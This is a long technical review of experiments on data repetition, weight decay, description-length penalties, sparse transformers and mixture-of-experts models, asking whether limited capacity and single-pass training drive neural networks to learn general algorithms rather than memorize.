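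By the end, the networks trained on the small set did much better on their training pictures than on new ones, so they had memorized a good deal. Yet they predicted new pictures almost as well as the matching networks trained on a hundred times as many different pictures. So until a network has nearly fitted its training set, using a single pass instead of repeated passes makes little difference to how well it generalizes. The network's design matters more. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns across a picture, did better on new pictures than a plain network and also learned faster when every picture was new.

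Two networks with similar scores may have learned different things, and results for images may not hold for text. Repetition can also help a network learn a general rule. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) describes transformers trained on modular multiplication. Those that trained on 600 million examples, each used once, did not learn the task. Others also trained on 600 million examples, but 450 million of these came from a random set of 25 million, each used 18 times. These networks reached 92% accuracy.

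*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a similar effect for in-context learning. Repeating some examples during training made this ability appear about twice as early, even though the test data contained no repetition. Both experiments used artificial tasks, but they are evidence against the idea that a single pass is the best way to get a network to learn a general method.

### How often a model can reuse text

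Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 language models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. One of the largest trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that trained once on 178 billion. They summarized their results with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

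effective tokens = *U* + 15*U*(1 − *e*^(−*r*/15))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *r* is the number of epochs after the first. By this formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

The formula has no way to represent harm from repetition, but harm does occur. In models that trained for 44 epochs, the loss on new text began to rise partway through. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treated every token as fresh and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

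added loss = *P* × *r* × *N*/*U*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a constant that depends on the training settings. During the first epoch *r* is zero, so there is no penalty for a model of any size. From the second epoch on, the penalty grows with the number of parameters per unique token. The single pass therefore protects large models as well as small ones, and spare capacity becomes a liability only when text repeats.

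Chai and Xiong found the same pattern when they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed close to four.

The best number of repeats also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that it differs substantially between high-quality sources. In Chai and Xiong's tests, a small model trained on code was clearly worse after 16 epochs than at its peak, while one trained on books was not.

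The spacing of repeats can matter even more. Chai and Xiong also trained models on each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it in later epochs. This raised the loss on new text by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, which is a very large increase. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on new text and on text the model had already seen. A small gap, which single-pass training also tends to produce, is therefore not enough to show that a model generalizes well.

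### Limited text and unlimited computation

If repetition harms large models because they have enough capacity to memorize the data, another way of discouraging memorization might remove the harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse at predicting new text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even when Kim and colleagues chose the best number of epochs for each. The best loss with these settings was about 3.75 nats per token.

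They then also tuned the weight decay. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights, and a detail that appears in only one document pushes them back up only once per epoch, so strong weight decay should hurt memorization more than it hurts the learning of general patterns. The best values were 8 to 32 times the usual 0.1.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Epochs | Loss on new text, in nats | Storage relative to the text |
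|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 3.78 | 0.5 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 3.60 | 1.1 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 3.51 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 3.47 | 5.0 |

The losses come from a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. It gives a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The last column is based on the assumptions that each parameter can store 3.6 bits and that each token takes about five bits to store, which is roughly the amount of information per token that these models still can't predict.

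With the right weight decay, each increase in model size improved performance. The largest model had enough capacity to store its training text about five times over, and it saw that text eight times, so neither limited capacity nor a single pass can explain why it generalized.

Strong weight decay may itself limit storage, which would partly support the capacity argument. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that small networks trained with strong weight decay and dropout stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. But even at that rate, the largest model would have had room for the whole text. And from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the best weight decay stayed the same and storage more than doubled, yet the loss on new text still fell. This evidence supports only the weaker claim that something has to discourage memorization, which need not be a shortage of parameters.

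Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty from repeating text by about 70%, but raised the loss in single-epoch training at every budget they examined. The loss may rise because a single pass already discourages most memorization, so strong weight decay mainly slows useful learning.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that the best weight decay rose by about 58% when they doubled the number of epochs and by about 32% when they doubled the size of the model. Models therefore need more weight decay when they have more opportunity to memorize.

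### Several models instead of one

Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models in each group had the same design but different random starting weights, and they trained on the same text in different orders. Three models of 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit was 3.34 with many such models, and 3.17 when both the number of models and their size could grow indefinitely.

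The best members for large ensembles were slightly overfitted, having been trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that these models learn different useful features of the data, which averaging combines. Baron and colleagues point out that adding parameters to one model speeds up overfitting, while adding them as separate models usually reduces it. The total number of parameters therefore does not determine how much a system overfits.

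A single model can keep most of the benefit of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, and its loss was also below 3.43, compared with about 3.60 for a model of the same size trained directly on the original text. A model of this size evidently has enough capacity for a much better solution than direct training produced.

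These experiments are small. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens of original text, and their largest model had seven parameters for every token in the 200-million-token set. Current language models have many tokens for every parameter, so they are far less able to memorize their whole corpus. The results show that models can generalize even when they have ample storage and see the data repeatedly, but they don't show how much limited storage and a single pass each contribute to generalization in a full-sized training run.

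### Why one epoch is not one exposure

The training run in *OPEN-1B* (2026) was close to a true single pass. It used 400 billion tokens from a pool of about 450 billion and repeated no document. But the developers did not remove near-duplicates between two large web collections, so the model could still train on almost the same page more than once.

Unprocessed web data are much more repetitive. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that 67% of a pool of 38.7 billion web documents were exact copies of others. Of the remaining documents, 23% were near-copies, such as the same article with a different header. After removing these duplicates, it deliberately included up to seven copies of the highest-quality pages on each topic and left out much of the lowest-quality text. The report counts one run through the resulting 5.93 trillion tokens as one epoch, although the model could train on the same page up to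 seven times in that epoch.

Droste and colleagues give similar figures for their German and English model. The sources for its main training phase contain about 16.35 trillion tokens, and repeats bring the total to 23.05 trillion. The best web text and the synthetic text are used two to six times, and one collection of high-quality German web text is used 8.4 times. The mixture also includes rephrased pages, questions and answers based on web pages, and machine translations. A fact on one English page could therefore appear in the training data in several wordings and in two languages.

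The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. The developers said that repeating the most valuable sources too often had been a bottleneck in training the first model, so they kept a wider range of web pages and generated more rephrased text.

Rephrased text may act as repetition during training. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), texts with the same meaning push the weights of a more capable model in the same direction, much as exact copies do. The number of texts that match in meaning also increases rapidly as a corpus grows. A corpus with no copied documents can therefore become more repetitive, in effect, as the model and corpus grow.

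A model may learn little from a fact that truly appears only once. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) describes an experiment that added new facts to the training of partly pretrained models, either once or in ten different wordings. The models learned the facts less well from one exposure than from ten. Models from the last stage of pretraining even gave the facts they had seen once a lower probability at the end of the experiment than at the start. Much of what a model learns about particular people and places during pretraining probably depends on repeated exposure.

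A single pass still reasonably describes current pretraining on most web text. It does not describe the best sources, which models often train on two to eight times, or common facts, which appear far more often in the training data. The repeats probably have little effect on the average loss. Chai and Xiong fitted a formula for the penalty from repetition, much like that of Lovelace and colleagues. By Chai and Xiong's formula, the four epochs over 570 billion tokens in *Loop the Loopies!* would add only about 0.002 bits per byte to the loss of its 20-billion-parameter model. That is a long extrapolation, since they fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters.

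### Which step survives

The third step of the original argument, that the loss can fall only if the model learns things that carry over to new text, holds for a true single pass. But repeated passes can also favour generalization. When text is limited, a model trained for several passes with strong weight decay predicts new text better than one trained for a single pass.

These experiments do not support the fourth step, from regularities to general algorithms. The language model comparisons mostly measured loss on new text, which a model can lower with either a general algorithm or many narrow rules. Modular multiplication requires a general rule more clearly than ordinary text does, and the networks succeeded at it only when some of the examples were repeated.

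## Experiments that penalize description length directly

Apart from methods such as weight decay, the training runs described so far did not penalize complexity. A network's size puts a ceiling on what it can store, but a solution that already fits under the ceiling gains nothing by getting shorter. Some researchers have instead put a price on complexity, by adding the length of the model's description to the quantity that training minimizes:

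total = bits for the data given the model + λ × bits for the model

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. With λ at one, it is the two-part code length of MDL.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) reports results for small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. One task was the language aⁿbⁿ, in which every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in aaabbb. A network that solves the task exactly by counting takes 139 bits to describe. Another network takes 430 bits to describe and encodes the training strings in fewer bits than the exact network does, but its loss on the test set is 13% above the optimum.

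| λ | Total for the exact network | Total for the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,531.8 | 1,488.2 |
| 0.1 | 1,545.7 | 1,531.2 |
| 0.15 | 1,552.6 | 1,552.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,601.3 | 1,703.2 |
| 1 | 1,670.8 | 1,918.2 |

The larger network takes 291 more bits to describe and saves 44 bits on the data, so the smaller, exact network scores better once λ reaches about 0.15. A 500-bit limit on the network's description length would allow both networks, and a 100-bit limit would exclude both.

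The larger network came from a search that limited the network's length but did not penalize length below that limit. Abudy and colleagues set the limit at about three times the length of the exact network. On all six languages they tested, the search returned a network at about that limit, 3.0 to 3.1 times as long as the exact one.

### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Penalizing description length requires a way to count the bits in a weight. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp pointed out in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that weight decay is already a crude way to do this. Suppose we round every weight to the same precision and use a code based on a zero-centred Gaussian. The number of bits needed for a weight then grows with its square, which is what weight decay penalizes. But this method encodes every weight at the same precision,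 although many would work just as well with rougher values.

Hinton and van Camp therefore replaced each weight with a bell curve that has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. A weight with a large σ is noisy, so the network can rely only on its approximate value. If the sender and receiver agree in advance on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cost of a noisy weight in bits is

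log₂(1/σ) + 0.72 × (σ² + μ² − 1)

A weight with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to describe. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight with a mean of 0 and a σ of 1 takes no bits, because its distribution is the same as the bell curve that the sender and receiver already share.

The bits-back argument explains why a noisy weight adds few bits to the description, even though the sender must transmit a precise value. Suppose the sender also wants to transmit an unrelated compressed file, and uses bits from that file instead of random bits to pick a value from the weight's bell curve. With steps of 0.001, transmitting the value of the 3.3-bit weight takes about 12 bits. After decoding all the data, the receiver can repeat the training, recover the same bell curve, and work out which bits of the file led to that value. This recovers about 8.7 bits of the file, so the weight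 adds a net 3.3 bits. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the idea to work by Wallace in 1990.

The variational code length is the expected loss plus the description length of the noisy weights. It changes smoothly with μ and σ, so gradient descent can minimize it. Hinton and van Camp warned that rounding the weights and counting their bits directly would make the search difficult, because the description length would then have no smooth derivative.

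Blier and Ollivier tested variational codes on image labels. When they gave the MNIST digits random labels, ordinary training memorized the labels, while variational training left no information about them in the weights. A penalty on description length should prevent such memorization, because random labels can't be compressed.

With real labels, variational training produced longer codes than prequential coding, even though variational training minimizes its code length directly and prequential coding counts no bits for the weights. The best variational code for MNIST took more than 22,000 bits, compared with 4,100 for the best prequential code. For CIFAR10, the figures were 89,000 and 45,300. The best variational network for CIFAR10 classified at most two-thirds of new images correctly, while the best prequential network got 93% right.

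Blier and Ollivier suggest several possible reasons. Gradient descent may not find the shortest variational code. A separate bell curve for each weight may also describe good networks poorly, because it can't represent two weights that may vary only together. Or the ideal code that the variational one approximates may itself be too long.

### Why small weights can be complicated

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) investigated why trained networks fail to learn aⁿbⁿ exactly. They built an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, that counts correctly for strings of any length. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one trained on strings with at most 21 a's and was correct up to 72 a's. At 73, its count had drifted enough that it began accepting strings with one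 b too few.

The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to push its internal switches fully on or off, which stops the count from drifting. The standard penalties penalize such weights heavily. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty, which is closely related to weight decay, sums their squares. Lan and colleagues instead wrote each weight as a fraction and counted the bits in its sign, numerator and denominator.

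| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.114 | 41 |

A small weight with many digits can hold more information than a large round one, including information about chance features of the training set. One of the trained networks had smaller weights and a slightly lower training loss than the exact network, so the exact network scored worse under L1 or L2 for every positive λ. With the bit count as the penalty, the exact network had the lower total, about 3,900 against 5,900.

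Lan and colleagues only compared scores, but Abudy and colleagues also searched for networks with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps those that score better. Their languages included nested brackets, nested sums and a small fragment of English. They put an exact network in the starting population, so the experiment mainly tests whether each objective keeps a correct solution. With a penalty on bits, the test loss ended within about 2% of the optimum for all six languages. It ended as much as 16% above the optimum with L1, 21% with L2 and 39% with only an upper limit on bits.

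Penalizing description length can still favour an approximation when the exact rule saves too few bits on the available data. For strings with two kinds of nested brackets, the search replaced an exact network of 579 bits with a less accurate one of 327 bits, which needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. A second search, which could change only the weights, shortened the exact network to 490 bits. At that size, the exact network would need about 19 times as much data to give the shorter total description, if its saving grew in proportion to the number of strings.

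Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from exact networks for three of the languages. With L1, L2 or no penalty, the networks moved away from the exact solution, and the description of their weights became 20 to 35 times longer. But without a penalty, the test loss stayed within about 1% of the optimum, so most of the extra digits in the weights made little difference to the predictions. If the weights were noisy, their description would not need to include those digits.

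Weight size is a better measure of complexity when weights have fixed precision. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, with weights restricted to multiples of a fixed step. If the shortest program for a function has *K* bits, the smallest total weight size of a network that computes it, measured in these steps, approaches *K*/log₂ *K* as *K* grows. For a program of a million bits, this would be about 50,000. So for very complex functions, a looped network with the smallest possible weights is also close to the shortest description. But training may not find that network, and ordinary transformers are not looped.

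### A price on bits for transformers

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a suitable way to measure the description length of transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They proved that some description-length objectives are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, its shortest total code becomes at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The constant doesn't depend on the data. The proof relies on a transformer's ability to simulate any program that fits within the transformer's time and memory limits, so weights that carry out a short program can have a short code.

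The practical version uses noisy weights, with groups of weights sharing an adjustable mixture of several bell curves. Weights that cluster around a few values then take fewer bits to describe. The test task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s.

| Starting weights | Price on bits | Bits for the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
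|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Yes | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Yes | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the longer strings. The hand-built solution's description was more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the solution training found, so the objective strongly favoured the right answer, but gradient descent never got close to it. Shaw and colleagues found a likely cause in a simpler network, where the shared mixture had collapsed into a single bell curve. The hand-built solution used several narrow ones, so its weights took far fewer bits to describe.

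### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of nonzero weights instead of charging for bits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This is a ceiling, but a very tight one. (At that sparsity, it takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight just to record where the nonzero weights are.)

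For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on Python code. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes (neurons or other single channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

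Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with two brackets. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model failed this way, as did dense models of similar ability. So even a compact circuit can be a heuristic that works only on a limited range of inputs.

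Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, models with fewer nonzero weights had a higher loss. A sparse model also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. They found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses sparse models with about 416 million parameters, but sets at most 90% of their weights to zero, which leaves at least about 42 million nonzero weights.

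When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits became smaller. The circuits became simpler because the model had more places to put the same number of connections, so their simplicity did not come from a small total parameter count.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found something similar when they trained a small model on children's stories with only eight of the 8,192 feed-forward neurons in each layer active at a time. The model matched the loss of a dense model with one-eighth as many feed-forward neurons. In 14 of 15 tests, a circuit of at most 50 neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, the compression produced superposition,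 with each dense neuron taking on a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons.

### The objective, the search and ordinary pretraining

Either the objective or the search method can keep a network from finding a short solution. For the LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ, the problem was the objective, because the standard penalties favoured an inexact network over the exact one. For the transformers on parity, the objective favoured the exact solution, but gradient descent didn't find it. In earlier work, Lan and colleagues used evolutionary search with a penalty on description length to find exact networks for several formal languages. This suggests that a better objective can work with a suitable search method, at least in very small networks.

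Single-epoch pretraining does not penalize description length, but it does remove the incentive to overfit. If the LSTMs saw new strings at every step, they would no longer gain by fitting chance patterns in the training set, and the exact network would have the lowest expected loss.

The exact network's advantage would be tiny, however. In the version of aⁿbⁿ that Lan and colleagues used, only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's, so a network that can count only to 72 would do almost as well, even on new data. A penalty on description length would still favour the exact network, because it has the shorter description.

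Ordinary training may favour simple networks in other ways. Yang and colleagues measured the difference between a network's prequential code length and the code length of the same data under its final weights. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, this difference correlated with generalization error at more than 0.9, although training had not penalized the difference. But the correlation doesn't show that training favours short descriptions.

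A network that has filled its storage also faces an indirect price, because every bit it uses for one thing is unavailable for another. The scaling law that Finzi and colleagues list gives a rough idea of how high this price could be. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, one more parameter would save about 160 bits over the whole run. At 3.6 bits of storage per parameter, that is about 45 bits of data for each bit of storage, while MDL charges only one. (Part of the saving comes from the extra computation that a larger model can do.)

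In principle, limited capacity could put strong pressure on a large language model to shorten its solutions. But the loss does not directly penalize the capacity a solution uses. Shortening a computation would lower the loss only if training also used the freed weights for something else. Gradient descent failed to find a much shorter solution to parity even when the objective directly rewarded shorter solutions.

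## Experiments with mixture-of-experts models: do added parameters buy memory or reasoning?

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its parameters on every token, so making it larger adds both storage and computation. If the larger model does better, either could be the reason. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can separate the two because it can store many more parameters with nearly the same computation per token.

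This makes MoE models a good test of the capacity argument. If scarce storage pushes a model toward general algorithms, then adding storage without changing the training text or the computation per token should improve the model's recall of facts but weaken its reasoning. If reasoning depends mainly on computation, the extra storage should have little effect on it.

### Routers and experts

Each layer of a dense transformer has one feed-forward network, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small learned router. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The rest of the model, including attention, still processes every token.

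Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. Suppose that, counted across all layers, each expert has 50 million parameters, and the parts that process every token have a billion. Then:

total parameters = 1 billion + 128 × 50 million = 7.4 billion

active parameters = 1 billion + 4 × 50 million = 1.2 billion

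Doubling the number of experts to 256 would raise the total parameter count to 13.8 billion and leave the active parameters at 1.2 billion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 2.9 gigabytes more, with almost no extra computation per token.

Recent models are even sparser. Tao and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active. Both use less than 4% of their parameters on any one token.

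### What one layer can memorize and compute

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared MoE and dense models on memorization and reasoning. They began with proofs about single-layer transformers.

In the memorization task, a model has to learn an arbitrary label, +1 or −1, for each of *n* random inputs. By the usual counting argument, the weights must hold at least *n* bits. A dense model uses all its weights on every input, so it needs on the order of *n* active parameters. An MoE model can divide the inputs among *K* experts, each of which stores only about *n*/*K* labels. The router needs about *m* parameters per expert, where *m* is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

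active parameters ≈ *n*/*K* + *Km*

The number of active parameters is smallest when *K* is √(*n*/*m*), where it is on the order of √(*nm*). For 100 million inputs and a width of 1,000, the MoE model has about 316 experts and 630,000 active parameters, compared with about 100 million for a dense model. But it still has slightly over 100 million parameters in total, so experts reduce the computation needed to look up a stored item but not the space needed to store it.

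The reasoning task uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The model has to decide whether a path of exactly two lines connects two given points. Such a path exists if some third point is joined to both, so the model has to check whether the lists of their neighbours share a point. Attention has to bring together enough information about both lists, and a narrow layer can't carry that much. The router chooses an expert only after this step, so no number of experts can recover the missing information.

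A dense one-layer transformer can solve the task if its width equals the number of points. An MoE model with *K* experts and the same total number of parameters has to be narrower by a factor of √*K*, because the size of each expert grows with the square of the width. With 64 experts, for example, it has an eighth of the width. Jelassi and colleagues prove that once *K* exceeds the order of (log *N*)², where *N* is the length of the input, the MoE model is too narrow to solve the task.

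The bound covers only one-layer models. A deeper model could spread the comparison over several layers, and a language model could also write out intermediate steps. The bound also shows only that experts can't replace width. It doesn't support the capacity argument's prediction that adding experts to a model of fixed width would make its reasoning worse.

### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. For memorization, they generated phone books with between 100,000 and three million entries, each pairing a random five-letter name with a random eight-digit number. They scored each model by the size of the largest phone book from which it could recall at least 90% of the numbers.

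This score depended on the total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with invented biographies agree closely, since using 32 experts reduced storage capacity per parameter by a factor of only about 1.3.

In the reasoning task, the models read a list of the edges in a random graph with 50 vertices and had to write out a shortest path between two given vertices. They trained on a million examples and were tested on 1,000 new ones. Adding experts helped little, while making the model wider consistently improved accuracy.

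These tasks are extreme cases, while ordinary text mixes the two kinds of problem.

### Models trained on text and mathematics

To test more realistic models, Jelassi and colleagues trained 20-layer models on 63 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass over a mixture of about 65 billion. They trained one group of models on educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text and worked problems.

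MoE and dense models with the same total number of parameters did about equally well on world knowledge questions, even though the MoE models used far fewer parameters on each token. The MoE models did worse than dense models of the same total size on commonsense and mathematics tests. Increasing active parameters helped more than adding experts.

The results look different when the models are matched by perplexity, which measures how well they predict new text. In that comparison, MoE models did better than dense ones on knowledge and about equally well on reasoning. The extra memory therefore didn't come at the expense of reasoning. The result also confirms that models with the same loss can have learned different things.

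Another experiment tested whether the models had memorized mathematics problems. They solved a larger share of problems from their training data than of similar new ones, and above 159 million total parameters this gap was larger for MoE models than for dense ones. The models memorized even though they had made only one pass over these data. But the data contained many solutions to the same problems, so a model could see each problem many times in one pass.

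### When more experts make mathematics worse

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for the capacity argument in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained MoE models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and routed each token to between 2 and 16 of them. All the models in the main experiment trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical.

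As the number of experts grew, the models got better at predicting both their training text and new text. Their scores also rose on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, scores rose at first but then fell as the number of experts kept growing, even though the models still got better at predicting text.

Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or roughly six billion parameters for this corpus. Knowledge scores kept improving as the models grew beyond that size.

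The capacity argument predicts the fall in GSM8K scores if ample storage lets a model avoid learning general methods. But adding experts also leaves each expert with less training data. If each token uses two experts, the average expert trains on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens when there are eight experts, but only about one billion when there are 256. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning suffers because of this shortage of data.

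Other parts of the experiment also suggest that storage is only part of the explanation. Among models with the same number of tokens per total parameter, those that used more experts on each token reasoned better, so computation matters too. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the learning rate or the initial weights produced a similar gap between knowledge and reasoning.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, rewarding correct answers. In a separate test, they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those near the peak.

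A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern. Adding experts improved scores on programming tests when the models had few active parameters, but when they had many, models with fewer experts did better. These models trained on the code for four epochs, so repetition may have contributed.

### Total parameters and average loss

Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, measured how well total and active parameters predict loss. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens. Total parameters alone accounted for 92.6% of the variation in loss (on a logarithmic scale), and active parameters alone for 64.1%. Their fitted formula is

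loss ∝ (total parameters)^−0.052 × (number of experts)^0.023 × (experts used per token)^−0.018

By this formula, doubling the total parameters lowers the loss by about 3.5% if the other two numbers stay the same. Doubling the experts used per token lowers it by only about 1.2%.

This supports the view that storage limits how well language models predict text. It provides little evidence about reasoning, because in Nakamura and colleagues' models, loss also kept falling while mathematics scores got worse.

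### A fair comparison depends on what stays equal

An MoE model has more storage than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but does less computation on each token than a dense model with the same total, so no comparison between the two can hold everything equal. *Mixture of Parrots* mostly matched total parameters and training tokens, which gave the dense models an advantage on any task that depends on computation.

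In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small MoE model reached a perplexity of 33.93 (lower is better). A dense model with the same computation per token reached 34.49, and one with the same total number of parameters reached 29.36. Whether the MoE model looks slightly better or much worse than a dense one therefore depends on whether the two are matched on computation per token or on total parameters.

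A third way to compare MoE and dense models is to match both total parameters and total training computation. The MoE model does less computation per token, so it can train on more tokens. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, found that MoE models did best in this comparison when about 20% of their parameters were active. At two billion parameters, such a model beat its dense counterpart by 0.0064 bits per character, but it trained on 4.6 times as much text.

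They also trained models with seven billion parameters. The dense model in the table below used about twice as much training compute as the MoE models. One MoE model trained on fresh text, while the other made several passes over a smaller dataset.

| Test | Dense | MoE, fresh text | MoE, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| BBH (varied, mostly reasoning) | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
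| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 32.3 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |

With fresh text, the MoE model did better on all four tests, including mathematics, so sparse models don't always reason worse than dense ones of the same total size. Li and colleagues conclude that repeating text mainly harms knowledge and has little effect on reasoning. The MMLU score fell to about chance, but the GSM8K score also fell by more than a quarter, so the contrast is not clear-cut.

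### More experts need more text

Whether an MoE model outperforms a dense one can depend on how much text they are trained on. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens, but better after four billion. An experiment that adds experts without adding text may therefore stop before the experts are trained enough to be useful.

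The number of training tokens per parameter could also explain why experiments disagree about reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning got worse when there were fewer than about 20 tokens per total parameter. In Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi's *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), adding experts at the same training computation improved both reasoning and overall scores, even without looping. But a typical small model in that study had at least 75 tokens per total parameter. If reasoning peaks near 20 tokens per parameter in other settings, adding experts should help it until text becomes scarce relative to parameters. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training text might favour sparser models.

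In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and MoE models with the same number of active parameters and varied how often the text repeated. With 80 million active parameters, the MoE models did better than the dense model when no text was repeated. The dense model could train on the same text eight times with little harm, but repetition began to harm the MoE models at four passes, and they fell behind the dense model at 32.

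The harm from repetition depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as MoE models with similar totals but only 80 million active parameters. Jha and colleagues also found that routers settle early in training, so each expert then trains on a small, nearly fixed share of the text. Strong dropout reduced the overfitting enough for MoE models to outperform dense ones even after 64 passes.

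These results are hard to reconcile with the worst-case bound in Zoubeirou Mayaki's *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026). In that bound, the error on new data depends on the active parameters and a small term for routing, so inactive experts have little effect. But Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model with few active parameters can fit a long list of arbitrary labels, and Jha and colleagues' experiments show that extra experts increase overfitting when text repeats.

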